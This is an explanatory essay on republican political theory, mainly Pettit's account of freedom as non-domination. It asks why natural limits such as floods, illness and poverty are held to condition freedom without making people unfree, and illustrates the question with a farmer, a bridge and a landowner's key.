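# Unfreedom imposed by agents and natural limits on choice in republican theory

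## Freedom, interference and domination

Republicanism, in political philosophy, is the view that a person is free when nobody has a master's power over her. The idea comes from the Romans, who used the word *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on the will of a *dominus*, or master. They counted the slave as unfree even if his master was kind and let him do much as he liked. A free person could act as she wished across a standard range of matters, with the law's protection, whatever anyone else thought. Writers in Renaissance Italy, seventeenth-century England and revolutionary America and France took up the idea, and since the 1990s a group of scholars has developed it into a modern theory that defines freedom as the absence of domination. The historian Quentin Skinner recovered much of the tradition, and the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, of Princeton University, has given the theory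 perhaps its most detailed form.

Natural limits are obstacles that no agent imposes, such as floods, illnesses and weak muscles. They can reduce what a person is able to do, sometimes severely, and a republican may want the state to do a good deal about them. But a flood has no will to which anyone could be subject, so on the republican view it does not make anyone unfree. Whether this view is sensible depends on what republicans mean by choice, interference and domination.

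### Choices, and interference in them

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines a choice by its options, which exclude one another, together exhaust the possibilities, and are up to the person, meaning that she can realise whichever she wishes. For example, a farmer who can cross the river to market by a bridge, wade it at a ford, or stay at home has one choice with three options. Crossing on the left side of the bridge and crossing on the right are not separate options, because the difference matters neither to her nor by any convention.

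Another agent interferes in a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A landowner who locks a bridge removes a walker's option of crossing. If he charges a toll, he replaces the option of crossing for free with that of paying to cross. If he falsely tells her that the planks are rotten, he misrepresents the option. Bribing her to stay at home is not interference. As Pettit (2024) points out in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, an offer that she can refuse leaves her existing options alone and adds another, in this case staying at home with the money.

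An obstacle counts as a hindrance only if the farmer does not control it. If she gave the landowner the key and told him to lock the bridge on race days, because she knows she would gamble away her takings, then he interferes on her instructions and she can call it off. This is controlled interference, which does not reduce her freedom. But a hindrance need not be wrongful, so the landowner still hinders her if he locks the bridge on his own initiative for an excellent reason and with every legal right.

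Four versions of the farmer's morning bring out where theories of freedom disagree:

1. A flood destroys the bridge.
2. The landowner locks the bridge.
3. The landowner holds the key to the bridge but leaves it open.
4. A mill owner upstream releases water for his own purposes and drowns the ford, without a thought for her.

### Hobbes, Berlin and the doorkeeper

Pettit sorts theories of free choice by three questions. Does a choice become unfree only when another agent has control over it, or can any obstacle make it unfree? Must the obstacle prevent an option, or is a penalty or a lie enough? Must it affect the option the person prefers, or can it affect any option? Two answers to each question make eight possible theories. Most have had few supporters, and Pettit compares the three associated with famous thinkers.

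Thomas Hobbes, in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), defines liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. Water held in by its banks lacks liberty, and so does a prisoner in chains. An impediment counts whether or not a person put it there, so a ruined bridge restricts liberty as much as a locked one. Impediments within the body don't count, and Hobbes thinks a man kept in bed by sickness lacks the power to move rather than the liberty. A farmer with a fever would therefore be at liberty to go to market, while a farmer facing an impassable river would not.

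In other respects the Hobbesian test of freedom is very easy to pass. Only prevention makes a person unfree. Hobbes holds that fear and liberty are consistent, so a man who pays a debt purely because he fears prison pays it freely, as nobody stopped him from keeping the money. A toll on the bridge, or a threat of a beating on the far side, would also leave the farmer at liberty. The prevention must also block the option the person prefers, because a free man is one who "is not hindered to do what he has a will to". If the farmer meant to use the ford all along, the lock on the bridge does not reduce her freedom. Hobbes accepted this consequence in a dispute with Bishop Bramhall, who asked about a man deciding whether to play tennis, unaware that someone had shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the shut door was no impediment until the man wanted to play.

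Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, rejected this view because it would let people free themselves by changing what they want. A prisoner would become free by learning to love his cell, and the landowner's lock would no longer make the farmer unfree if the farmer came to prefer cold water. Berlin compared options to doors. On his account, a person's freedom depends on how many doors are open to her, how wide they are open, and what lies beyond them, including the doors she has no intention of trying. *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit 2009), a lecture handout, describes the three ways of interfering as locking, jamming or concealing a door.

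Berlin also disagreed with Hobbes about what kind of obstacle takes away freedom. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he wrote that a person lacks political liberty only if other human beings prevent her from reaching a goal. He did not count himself unfree because he could not jump ten feet in the air or understand Hegel's more obscure pages. So for Berlin, the landowner's lock makes the farmer unfree, whether or not she wanted to use the bridge, but the flood does not.

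In the remaining case, the landowner holds the key but leaves the bridge open. For both Hobbes and Berlin, the farmer is free because nothing obstructs her. In the political version of the case, Berlin explicitly held that a liberal-minded despot could in principle leave his subjects more liberty than a democracy would, because liberty in his sense depends on how large an area a person is left to act in, not on who controls it.

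Republicans say that the farmer with the open bridge is unfree. Pettit argues that she can cross only because the landowner is willing to let her, and nothing would stop him from blocking her if he changed his mind. Pettit calls this standby control, as opposed to the active control of someone who has actually blocked the way. One of his modern examples is an employer who could dismiss a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time, so that she speaks only by permission. To dominate someone in a choice is to have this power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will, whether or not one ever uses it. Pettit adds that if freedom did not require the absence of such power, the farmer could become free by flattering the landowner, which he finds as absurd as becoming free by learning to like the ford.

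The handout also puts the disagreement in terms of probabilities, and the farmer's case is simple enough to work through. Leave out staying at home, and write P(Int if bridge) for the probability that the landowner would interfere if she chose the bridge. On Pettit's reading, Hobbes thinks her freedom more probable the lower this sum is:

P(bridge) × P(Int if bridge) + P(ford) × P(Int if ford)

Suppose the landowner is certain to stop her at the bridge and cannot stop her at the ford. The sum then equals P(bridge), the probability that she picks the bridge, and she can reduce it to zero by resolving never to go there. Berlin rules out this way of gaining freedom by requiring P(Int if bridge) and P(Int if ford) each to be low, whatever she prefers. Now suppose the landowner is friendly and has a one in a hundred chance of turning hostile today. He would certainly lock the bridge if he turned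 hostile and would never lock it otherwise. P(Int if bridge) is then 0.01, which should satisfy Berlin. But a republican wants the probability to stay low even on the supposition that the landowner is hostile, and on that supposition it is 1. Making him less likely to turn hostile would lower the 0.01 but not the 1. Something like a public right of way, enforceable against him in court, would lower the 1.

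The right of way also shows why domination comes in degrees. Pettit says it varies with how heavy a penalty the powerful party can impose, how difficult or dangerous imposing it would be for him, how easily he could bring himself to do it, and whether his advantage is lasting or, like a mugger's on a dark street, temporary. Republicans care mainly about the free person, who is secure against such power in the basic liberties, so not every dominated choice is a political emergency. The basic liberties are the choices that matter for living well in her society, such as moving about and making a living. Pettit judges whether people have enough security by the "eyeball test", which requires that they be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on anyone's power to interfere. Someone who held the key to the only dry road to market might give others such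 a reason, while someone who held the key to an ornamental footbridge probably would not.

### Four cases, three verdicts

The three theories classify the farmer's four mornings as follows.

| Case | Hobbes | Berlin | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flood destroys the bridge | Unfree, if she prefers the bridge | Not unfree | Not unfree |
| 2. Landowner locks the bridge | Unfree, if she prefers the bridge | Unfree | Unfree |
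| 3. Landowner holds the key, leaves the bridge open | Free | Free | Unfree |
| 4. Mill owner drowns the ford | Unfree, if she prefers the ford | Unclear | Depends on what he knows |

The entries for the flood say "not unfree" rather than "free" because Berlin and Pettit agree that the flood does not make the farmer unfree, but disagree about whether she is still free. Berlin (2006), in *What is political liberty?*, a draft from the early 1950s published after his death, held that political liberty means not being forbidden to do a thing, "whether in fact he can do it or not". By that standard, she is still at liberty to cross the bridge even though the flood has washed it away. Pettit finds this odd. He holds that freedom in a choice presupposes the capacity to take each of its options, so with the bridge gone she is neither free nor unfree in the original three-way choice. In his 1997 terminology,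 the flood "conditions" her freedom, while the landowner "compromises" it. She may still be perfectly free in the remaining choice between using the ford and staying at home.

The mill owner is harder to classify. He flooded the ford by deliberately opening the sluice, but he did not mean to do anything to the farmer. Berlin's 1958 lecture supports two different answers. Berlin first says that coercion implies "deliberate interference", which would exclude the mill owner's act. About a page later, he makes the test of oppression the part that other people play in frustrating one's wishes, directly or indirectly, "with or without the intention of doing so", which would include it. His discussion of poverty in the earlier draft is closer to the second view. He says there that the phrase "economic freedom" gets its force from the thought that the poor suffer from something other people do which,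 if not deliberate, is at least avoidable once someone attends to it.

A mill owner who acts without a thought for the farmer may or may not know that his sluice controls the ford, and for republicans the difference matters a good deal. Pettit holds that a person must interfere knowingly, whereas writers such as the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs hold that a person can interfere without knowing it. Pettit also maintains that a dominator must be aware of his power. Someone who does not know that he has the means to interfere has what Pettit calls a "material power of interfering", but he is not actually able to interfere. On these definitions, if the mill owner has never heard of the ford, he neither interferes with the farmer nor dominates her, and his water has the same status as the flood. If he knows that his sluice controls the ford but does not care who uses it, he can close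 her route whenever he likes. He then seems to dominate her just as the landowner with the key does, on dry days as well as wet ones.

A more basic difficulty is that the flood and the locked bridge leave the farmer with the same options, using the ford or staying home, and fording has the same results in both cases. Pettit observes that Berlin merely stipulates that an obstacle must come from other people to reduce freedom, whereas republicans derive this requirement from a deeper principle, that only another agent's control makes a choice properly unfree. But anyone inclined to call the flood a loss of freedom will not accept that principle without an argument. Pettit argues against Berlin that the better theory makes freedom the more demanding ideal, but that standard cannot settle the matter here, because a theory that counted floods would seem to demand more. He replies that republican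 theory already demands as much as Hobbes's, since it requires the capacity to choose before the question of control arises. If natural obstacles matter enough to count against that capacity, it is fair to ask why the farmer's freedom should depend on whether a river or a landowner closed the bridge.

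## Hindrances that compromise freedom and hindrances that only condition it

Pettit accepts that the farmer loses something in the flood, but in *Republicanism* (1997) he distinguishes two ways a hindrance can affect a person's freedom. It *compromises* her freedom when it puts her under another agent's control, as the landowner's lock does. It *conditions* her freedom when it leaves her with fewer undominated choices, or makes them harder to exercise, without putting her under anyone's control. Floods and fevers condition freedom, and so, less obviously, do some things that people deliberately do to one another by force, such as enforcing a speed limit.

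### The wording since 1997

In the 1997 scheme, interference dominates when it is arbitrary. Pettit (2002), in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, a reply to Quentin Skinner, explains that a power of interference is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to track the "avowed or readily avowable interests" of the person exposed to it. A law is not arbitrary if something forces its makers to track the interests that people living under it share and could openly acknowledge, and no others. Such a law only conditions freedom, meaning that it reduces the range of undominated choices people have or the ease with which they can make them. A hindrance can reduce one without the other. For example, a flood that washes away a bridge reduces a farmer's range of choices, but if the bridge is still standing under a foot of water, she can cross with more difficulty.

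*On the People's Terms* (2012) changes both the verbs and the test. It replaces "compromise" with "invade" and "condition" with "vitiate", and interference now dominates when the person who suffers it does not control it. The book's opening chapter, *Freedom as non-domination* (Pettit, 2013), starts from freedom in a single choice and then explains a person's free status in terms of her freedom over a common range of choices, which common norms and laws secure. The verbs therefore apply to choices first, and a farmer can lose a crossing to the river without losing her standing as a free person.

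In this scheme, invasion and domination always occur together, as Lio notes in a review of the 2012 book. Domination therefore involves invasion even when the dominating agent does nothing, although the word "invasion" ordinarily refers to an act. A landowner who keeps the key in his pocket for forty years without using it is invading the farmer's choice the whole time.

In the *Oxford Handbook of Republicanism* (2024), Pettit treats "condition" as equivalent to "vitiate", and "compromise" as equivalent to "invade". A hindrance that conditions or vitiates a choice removes or reduces the person's capacity to make it. One that compromises or invades a choice gives another agent control over it, and only this makes the choice "properly unfree". Describing conditioning as a loss of capacity fits floods well and laws slightly less well. A speed limit leaves the driver physically able to speed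 but attaches a fine to doing so. Since Pettit holds that a penalty replaces one option with another, the driver has lost the option of speeding without a fine. This counts as a reduced capacity only if "capacity" covers more than strength, skill and equipment.

### Why fair laws fall on the same side as floods

If every enforced law compromised freedom, a republican state would make its citizens unfree just by governing them. Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, accepted something close to this. They held that all law takes away liberty, and that a good law makes up for this by preventing more interference than it imposes. Republican writers mostly refused to describe law this way, and Pettit cites John Locke's remark that a law hardly deserves the name of confinement if it only hedges people in "from Bogs and Precipices". He also quotes what he wrote in 1997 about any system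 of law, however well it counters domination: "it does not compromise freedom, as we put it, but it does condition it".

Traffic law shows a further reason to treat such restrictions as less serious. Nobody could have the liberty to drive on whichever side of the road she likes, because people could not all exercise it at once. Pettit thinks norms or laws have to shape the basic liberties so that everyone can exercise them together, and the rules of the road do this for travel. The rule that stops a driver from using the left-hand lane helps make the liberty to drive available to everyone, including her.

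Skinner read the tradition differently. As Pettit reconstructs the disagreement, Skinner thinks that republican freedom requires the absence of domination and also, as a separate and equal demand, the absence of interference. Pettit thinks that it requires only the absence of domination, with interference as a secondary offence. He compares the two accounts by ranking four situations, which are easy to stage at the bridge:

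1. The bridge is public and open, so there is neither interference nor domination.
2. The landowner has locked it, so there is both.
3. The landowner holds the key and leaves the bridge open, so there is domination without interference.
4. A council that answers equally to everyone in the district bans heavy carts from the bridge, so there is interference without domination.

Both accounts put the first situation at the top and the second at the bottom. On Skinner's account the third and fourth are equally bad, whereas Pettit ranks the landowner's unused key below the council's ban. Pettit's evidence is mainly historical. Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English republican, held that a slave is still a slave when his master is "the best and gentlest man in the world", and in the eighteenth century Richard Price denied that people under kind and fair masters were free. Pettit finds it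 hard to think of any passage in which these writers seriously complain about the restrictions of a fair rule of law.

The quotations are decent evidence of how the tradition ranked masters and laws, but much weaker evidence about floods, because they compare one human arrangement with another. Yet Pettit's scheme puts the flood in the same class as the cart ban, so the ranking seems to apply to floods too. A farmer who walks across the landowner's open bridge would then be worse off in terms of freedom than a farmer who has no bridge, even though only the first can reach the market without getting wet. Pettit can answer that he is ranking offences against freedom, not misfortunes in general, and that a sensible person might well choose the landowner over the flood. Anyone who still finds the ranking perverse has a reason to doubt the distinction.

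A single event can also both compromise and condition a person's freedom. Suppose a robber breaks the farmer's arm. If she had lost the use of it in a fall instead, she would have lost the same choices. Pettit distinguishes this loss of choice from the further evil that the robber assumed control over her, and he thinks the further evil explains why people find it worse to lose options to crime than to accident.

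### Unfree and non-free

A motorist under a fair speed limit is not free to speed without penalty. The 1997 scheme also has to deny that she is unfree to do so, so it calls her "non-free". Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, explains why Pettit needs this third category. Citing footnotes on pages 26 and 56 of *Republicanism*, he attributes to Pettit the claim that any interference which makes someone unfree in a choice also compromises her freedom as a person. If "not free to speed" implied "unfree to speed", every motorist would be something like a serf. Pettit can avoid this conclusion only if a person can be non-free without being unfree.

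The Handbook chapter extends this idea to prisoners, who can still count as free persons provided they continue to live under the same system of protection as everyone else, even though that system restrains them for their crimes. The cell door is locked at least as firmly as the landowner's bridge, but the lock is controlled differently. A warder who could beat or starve a prisoner on a whim would dominate him in the ordinary way.

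Beaumont argues that John Stuart Mill had a better account of such cases. Suppose the law forbids an aristocrat to flog his servants, and he sincerely says he has no interest in a system of equal liberties. If a law dominates whomever it coerces without tracking their avowable interests, this one seems to dominate the aristocrat, and Pettit would have to call him an unfree person merely because he can't make other people unfree. Mill could say more simply that the law takes away the aristocrat's freedom to flog, but that he has no right to that freedom and is still a free person.

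Beaumont adds that Pettit's view begs the question against someone like Nietzsche, who objected to systems of mutual protection partly because they reduced the freedom of those he thought worthy to dominate. Pettit could reply that his definition includes interests people could readily avow as well as those they do avow, and that the aristocrat presumably has an interest in not being flogged. But the more readily Pettit credits people with interests they sincerely disclaim, the less his test protects them against rulers who claim to know their interests better than they do. Mill's description of the case avoids this problem, but it requires accepting that fair laws make people unfree in some of their choices.

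### The capacity requirement

The landowner can only control whether the farmer crosses the bridge if there is a bridge for her to cross. Pettit concludes that a person who cannot take one or more of the options in a choice will "not even be a candidate for enjoying freedom in that choice". The test for freedom in a choice therefore has two steps:

1. Leaving aside anything that other agents do to control the choice, can the person take each of the options? If she cannot, she is non-free in that choice.
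2. If she can, does another agent have the power to hinder any of the options at will, in a way that she does not control? If so, she is unfree. Otherwise she is free.

The proviso in the first step is needed because a locked bridge also leaves the farmer unable to cross. Pettit covers this with the word "otherwise", since the question of control presupposes that the choice is otherwise unconstrained and within her capacity. Without the proviso, the landowner would not count as making her unfree if he locked the bridge so well that she lost the capacity to cross it. In the second step, the clause about her own control exempts arrangements like the drinker's, who has a friend keep the key to his alcohol cupboard.

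The two steps sort most cases easily, but they lead to an odd result when both kinds of hindrance are present. Suppose the farmer has broken her leg and the landowner has also locked the bridge. On a strict reading of the test, she is non-free to walk to market, and the lock makes her unfree only once her leg has mended. A republican would probably say that the landowner still dominates her as a person, because he controls her crossings over months and years. That seems right, but it means we have to look beyond the single choice to see what is wrong with the lock.

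Pettit has given capacity more weight over time. In the 2002 paper he distinguishes *formal* freedom, the absence of domination, from *effective* freedom, which also requires the resources to enjoy it. On this account, a penniless or bedridden farmer whom nobody dominates is formally but not effectively free. In 2024 he writes that republican freedom in a choice has to be effective or real and "not merely formal", so the same farmer now lacks freedom in the choices that illness closes to her, although she is not unfree on either account.

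Beaumont's account of Pettit's writings from the 2000s makes the two positions look closer together. He uses Pettit's phrase "outright" freedom of choice for what a person has when nothing incapacitates her. This freedom has a social component, which depends on obstacles that other people create, and a non-social one, which depends on physical obstacles such as a disability that prevents walking, psychological ones such as a failure of memory, and natural ones such as a mountain in the way. An obstacle can block an option or merely make it harder or more burdensome to take. The flood therefore takes away the farmer's outright freedom to cross but only conditions her social freedom, without compromising it.

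Republicans grant that the farmer is not free to cross, that this is a loss, and that the state should often do something about it, but they do not call her "unfree". Some critics reply that incapacity is a form of unfreedom. For republicans, this is more than a dispute about a word, because "unfree" marks a difference in what has gone wrong and therefore in what would put it right. A non-free farmer needs a bridge, whereas an unfree one needs someone to take away the landowner's power over her, which a second bridge on his land would not do.

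### Natural limits that leave people in someone's power

Natural limits reduce freedom most directly by narrowing what people can do. They also make people easier to dominate. Suppose that after the flood the only way across the river is a ferry, and the ferryman carries whom he pleases. The flood has not made the farmer unfree, but the ferryman now has the power to do so, which he lacked while the bridge stood, and she has reason to keep his favor.

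Pettit says that infirmity, ill health and poverty can expose people to control by others. A bedridden woman depends on whoever brings her meals, and a labourer with no savings may have to put up with an employer whom a richer labourer would leave. Pettit calls such constraints doubly objectionable when they make domination easier, because they remove some of a person's choices and may leave her needing permission for others. He counts them, along with sexist and racist norms, as sources of structural domination, although particular people and organisations still do the dominating. In practice, a serious natural limit probably brings some dependence of this kind more often than not.

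In Lio's summary, others can secure a person's freedom by giving her resources and by protecting her, so the state has two duties. Pettit says that a society must first ensure, as far as possible, that a lack of health, resources or information does not block people from the basic liberties. Second, and "even more saliently", it must ensure that nobody else controls how they exercise those liberties. Laws that serve the first duty remedy or compensate for disadvantages, while laws that serve the second define and defend the basic liberties.

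Neither duty can replace the other. A legal right to board the ferry does not help a farmer who can't pay the fare. If the landowner pays it for her as a favour, she gets across, but he can stop paying when she annoys him, so she has overcome a natural limit by becoming subject to his power. An entitlement to a ferry pass that no official could withdraw at will would let her cross without depending on anyone's favour. Republicans therefore have to care about the terms of help as well as the amount.

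The first duty also covers the basic liberties only up to the level at which people can look one another in the eye. Pettit allows that everyone may securely enjoy the liberty to travel while only some can afford a chauffeur or a yacht. He expects even this level to require a good deal of redistribution. A state that can provide all this is probably also strong enough to dominate its citizens, so Pettit wants constitutional arrangements that keep the state's power under the citizens' control.

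### Sorting the cases

The table applies the two steps to seven hindrances. The last column lists people who would dispute the entry, or the view that would lead someone to dispute it.

| Hindrance | Is capacity lost? | Does another agent have control? | Republican verdict | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood destroys the bridge | Yes | No | Non-free | Hobbes, and others who count any external obstacle |
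| Illness keeps the farmer in bed | Yes | No | Non-free | Those who think incapacity is itself unfreedom |
| Poverty puts the ferry fare out of reach | Yes | Not through poverty alone | Non-free, and exposed to domination | Those who blame the rules that people uphold |
| The landowner locks the bridge | Only through his act | Yes | Unfree | Hobbes, if she prefers the ford |
| The landowner holds the key in reserve | No | Yes | Unfree | Hobbes and Berlin |
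| A fair traffic law forbids speeding | Only the capacity to speed without penalty | No, if the law does not dominate | Non-free | Bentham, Skinner and Beaumont |
| A fair court sends a thief to prison | Only through the state's act | No, if he keeps equal protection | Non-free, but still a free person | Anyone who takes a locked cell as the model of unfreedom |

Poverty is the hardest of these to classify. In 2002 Pettit listed it among the "nonintentional obstacles", along with ill health, handicap, lack of talent and the unintended effects of other people's actions. That makes being unable to afford the ferry much like being too ill to board it. But a farmer without the fare is physically able to board. The ferryman stops her under rules of property and payment that people made and could change.

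The answer also depends on which of Pettit's texts one follows. The 2002 paper sorts obstacles by whether anyone intended them. Beaumont, citing page 26 of *Republicanism*, says Pettit counts obstacles for which people are accountable through intention or negligence. On that wider test, a district might have made its poorest farmers unfree without anyone intending it, if it left them without a crossing for years when it could easily have provided one.

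## Why another's will might matter more than a force of nature

The flood and the landowner's lock leave the farmer with the same options, so if the lock is worse for her freedom, the reason must be its source. Rousseau, Kant and Berlin held that people can put up with necessity in a way they cannot put up with another person's will. Pettit argues that nobody becomes free by winning a powerful person's favour. Others point out that a landowner, unlike a river, can disrespect the farmer.

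These arguments all support the claim that domination makes people unfree. But to deny that the flood makes the farmer unfree, a republican needs the further claim that *only* domination does. Someone who thinks that landowners and floods both make people unfree accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

### Dependence on things and dependence on people

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *Emile, or Education* (1762), describes how a tutor should bring up an imaginary boy. In the second book he distinguishes dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on people, which comes from society. His argument goes roughly like this:

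1. Dependence on things has no moral character, so it does no harm to freedom and breeds no vices.
2. Dependence on people is disordered. It breeds every vice, and corrupts master and slave alike.
3. The cure is to make dependence on people more like dependence on things, by putting law in the place of individuals and giving it a force that no individual can overcome.

The third step makes it less surprising that Pettit classes fair laws with floods, since Rousseau wanted citizens to face the law as they face the weather, as something nobody can bend against them. But the first step already assumes the claim in dispute. If dependence on a river has no moral character, then the river does no wrong. That shows the river does no harm to *freedom* only if freedom is itself a moral relation between people, which Rousseau asserts without argument.

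"Dependence on people" is also too broad, since everyone depends on other people for nearly everything. Pettit objects only to dependence on a particular person's good will. John Lawless (2017), in *Agency in Social Context*, recounts Pettit's example of a patient who cannot raise his hand without a physical therapist's help. If the law guarantees him affordable therapy, or the market supplies it, the patient still needs other people, but no particular person decides whether he gets it. Rousseau's solution works the same way, because people still need one another but no one has the discretion to refuse.

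In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin quotes a shorter remark by Rousseau from the same book: "the nature of things does not madden us, only ill will does". This is a loose version of the French, in which Rousseau says that it is in human nature to endure patiently the necessity of things, but not the ill will of others. Rousseau is giving advice on how to refuse a child. He says that a child who is told there is none left never rebels against the answer, unless the child thinks it is a lie.

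This is a good observation about children, but it shows that anger depends on what people *believe* about the source of an obstacle. Rousseau knew this and used it. Later in the same book he advises the tutor to let the boy think he is always in charge while the tutor secretly arranges everything, and remarks that no subjection is so complete as one that keeps up the appearance of freedom. The boy endures the tutor's arrangements patiently because he mistakes them for natural necessity. On the republican view, he is still about as thoroughly dominated as anyone could be, so whether an obstacle angers people is a poor guide to whether they are dominated.

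The phrase "only ill will" causes a further problem for republicans. The landowner who leaves the bridge open out of kindness bears the farmer no ill will, and the gentle slave master whom republican writers like to cite bears none toward his slaves. Taken literally, the remark would support a theory on which a master takes away his slaves' freedom only if he is malicious. Berlin doesn't take it literally, since under the test of oppression he goes on to give, people can oppress someone by frustrating their wishes unintentionally.

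Kant comes closer to what republicans need. He was reading *Emile* in the mid-1760s, and in notes he wrote in his own copy of *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* he grants that everyone depends on external things and often has to give way to nature. But he thinks it far harder, and more unnatural, to be subject to another human being's will than to bear this "yoke of necessity", a phrase that Rousseau had also used. He gives several reasons:

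- The movements of matter follow rules, whereas human wilfulness does not.
- A storm may drive a man into a cave, but it leaves him in peace once he is there. A master comes looking for him, and because a master has reason, he is better at tormenting people than all the elements.
- It is absurd and perverse that a person should have no will of his own and that another soul should move his limbs.

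The first two reasons hold for most masters and most weather, but not all. A river can flood without warning, and a landowner can lock his bridge every Tuesday for forty years. Even where the reasons hold, they show only that masters tend to be more dangerous than storms. That is a difference of degree, so a bad enough storm could be just as dangerous as a master.

The last reason is that if freedom means the farmer decides and nobody else does, only another person can take it from her. A flood leaves her with less to decide, but she alone decides whether to use the ford or stay at home. When the landowner holds the key to the bridge, he has the final say over whether she crosses it, even if he always says yes.

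This is probably the best argument in the tradition for the "only" claim, but it depends on a narrow idea of freedom. Suppose the flood catches the farmer on the bank and sweeps her a mile downstream. Neither she nor anyone else has decided where she will end up. Anyone who thinks freedom requires that she decide, and not merely that no one else decides for her, will say that the water has made her unfree.

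### Flattering a landowner

In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit tries to show that Berlin's own case against Hobbes leads beyond Berlin to the republican view. Pettit sets out Berlin's argument about the prisoner who learns to like his cell in six steps, and then constructs a parallel argument about ingratiation. With the farmer in place of his letters, the two look like this:

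| Step | Adaptation (Berlin against Hobbes) | Ingratiation (Pettit against Berlin) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose the farmer is free as long as nothing blocks the option she prefers. | Suppose the farmer is free as long as nobody interferes with any of her options. |
| 2 | The bridge is locked, the ford is open, and she prefers the bridge. So she is unfree. | The landowner can lock the bridge and is inclined to do it. So she is unfree. |
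| 3 | If she preferred the ford, she would be free. | If he were inclined to leave the bridge open, she would be free. |
| 4 | So she can make herself free by coming to prefer the ford. | So she can make herself free by flattering him until he is inclined to leave it open. |
| 5 | But nobody becomes free just by adapting to an obstacle. | But nobody becomes free just by ingratiating herself with someone who can interfere. |
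| 6 | So the supposition in step 1 is false. | So the supposition in step 1 is false. |

Berlin concludes from the first argument that all the doors must be open, and Pettit concludes from the second that there must also be no doorkeeper who could close them at will. In both cases a person seems to gain freedom by accommodating herself to whatever stands in her way, and Pettit thinks this is absurd in the second case if it is absurd in the first.

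The argument depends mainly on step 5, where the two cases differ. Learning to like the ford doesn't get the farmer across the bridge, but successfully flattering the landowner does. A defender of Berlin could therefore reject adaptation and still say that flattery makes her freer, even if it compromises her dignity somewhat. Lawless reports that Pettit answers this in *On the People's Terms* by arguing that one person's power to interfere at will in another's choice changes the options themselves. The farmer used to choose between the bridge and the ford. Now she chooses between the ford and the bridge *if the landowner allows it*. Flattery makes his permission more likely, but she still needs it. There is a separate dispute about whether her complaint is about his power or about the chance that he will use it.

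Pettit also suspects that Berlin would have liked the republican view if he had recognised it as a distinct position. Berlin wrote that a free person needs room in which he is "legally accountable to no one" for his movements, and people are still in some way accountable to a doorkeeper who never closes a door.

Winning people over is not wrong in itself. *Freedom*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, contrasts winning over a friend with winning over a husband who holds power over his wife. Someone who charms a friend into walking to market with her gains company, but a wife who charms such a husband into letting her go gains his permission, which she may have to earn again next week.

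None of this applies to the flood, because step 4 has no equivalent. The river has no inclinations for the farmer to change. She can watch the water level, wait for a dry spell or build a higher bridge. These measures may work very well, but they depend on how water behaves and do not require her to please anyone. If a god really did raise and lower the river as he pleased, as people who sacrifice to river gods believe, a republican ought to agree that he dominated them.

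So landowners do differ from floods in that they can be flattered. But a stubborn landowner who cannot be flattered still holds the key, so being open to flattery is a symptom of his power rather than what the power consists in. The argument also gives no reason to exclude floods from a theory of unfreedom. We could hold that the farmer is free to cross only if nobody can close the bridge at will and no natural obstacle closes it. Flattery would not make her free on this theory either, since the landowner would still have his key. The theory therefore passes Pettit's test, yet it implies that the flood makes her unfree.

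Berlin's argument, if anything, supports counting floods as a source of unfreedom. A farmer cut off by high water does not become free to reach the market by losing interest in it, just as the prisoner does not become free by losing interest in the street. If this intuition helps to show that the prisoner is unfree, it should help to show that the farmer is too. Pettit can reply that she was non-free before she lost interest and is non-free afterwards. That is consistent, but it relies on his distinction and gives no independent support for it. The point about permission has the same problem. "The bridge if the river stays low" has the same form as "the bridge if he allows it", and only someone who already thinks permission is special will say that the second condition makes the farmer unfree and the first does not.

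### Resentment and respect

P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives a reason why permission might be special. If someone treads on my hand by accident, Strawson observes, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt or malice, but only in the second case will I resent it in a particular way. Resentment is a response to the attitude that another person's conduct shows. This is why it looks ridiculous when directed at a thing, as when Xerxes, according to Herodotus, had his men give the Hellespont three hundred lashes after a storm wrecked his bridges across it.

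In *A Theory of Freedom* (1988), the philosopher Stanley Benn connects interference with the demand for justification. He imagines Alan sitting on a beach and splitting pebbles. Betty may ask Alan what he is doing, but he doesn't have to justify it to her. If she handcuffs him or takes away all the pebbles within his reach, she owes him a justification. Suppose instead that a wave carries off the pebbles. Alan has lost exactly what he would have lost to Betty, but he has nobody to demand a justification from.

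Benn's explanation is that people make choices and form projects, which distinguishes them from things that are, in a phrase Lawless quotes, "carried away by the tide of events". To interfere with someone for no good reason is to treat her as one of those things. Lawless gives the example of a mugger who forces a pedestrian to hand over his purse. The pedestrian's own hand does the work, but the project belongs to the mugger, who has made an instrument of him. The argument can be put in four steps:

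1. A person has projects, and other people owe them some regard.
2. Only a being that can take someone's projects into account can disregard them.
3. A river cannot take anything into account.
4. So an obstacle that comes from another person's will can wrong someone in a way that a flood cannot.

Lawless thinks Berlin's line about ill will may be too strong. His weaker claim, which is hard to deny, is that natural limits frustrate or exasperate people, while coercion and domination outrage them. He adds that some philosophers treat this difference as evidence that interference is on the whole worse than a comparable natural limit.

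But being wronged is not the same as being made unfree, and either can happen without the other. A friend who forgets the farmer's wedding gives her something to resent but leaves her choices unchanged. If the landowner locks his bridge on his own initiative but for an excellent reason, she has no grounds for resentment, yet the republican still says that he makes her unfree. The kind landowner who never uses his key is even harder to explain in terms of wrongs, because his will towards her is good by Strawson's standard.

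A republican can reply that respect is about more than goodwill. Suppose the landowner could grant a public right of way without losing anything, but prefers people to thank him. He wishes the farmer well, but her journeys still depend on his discretion, and she might well resent that. This version of the appeal to respect fits domination much better, since it concerns the terms on which two people live together rather than the feelings of one of them. It also fits Pettit's eyeball test, since being able to look others in the eye matters between people, not between a person and a river. The philosopher Frank Hindriks also appeals to respect, in the dispute over obstacles that people cause without intending them.

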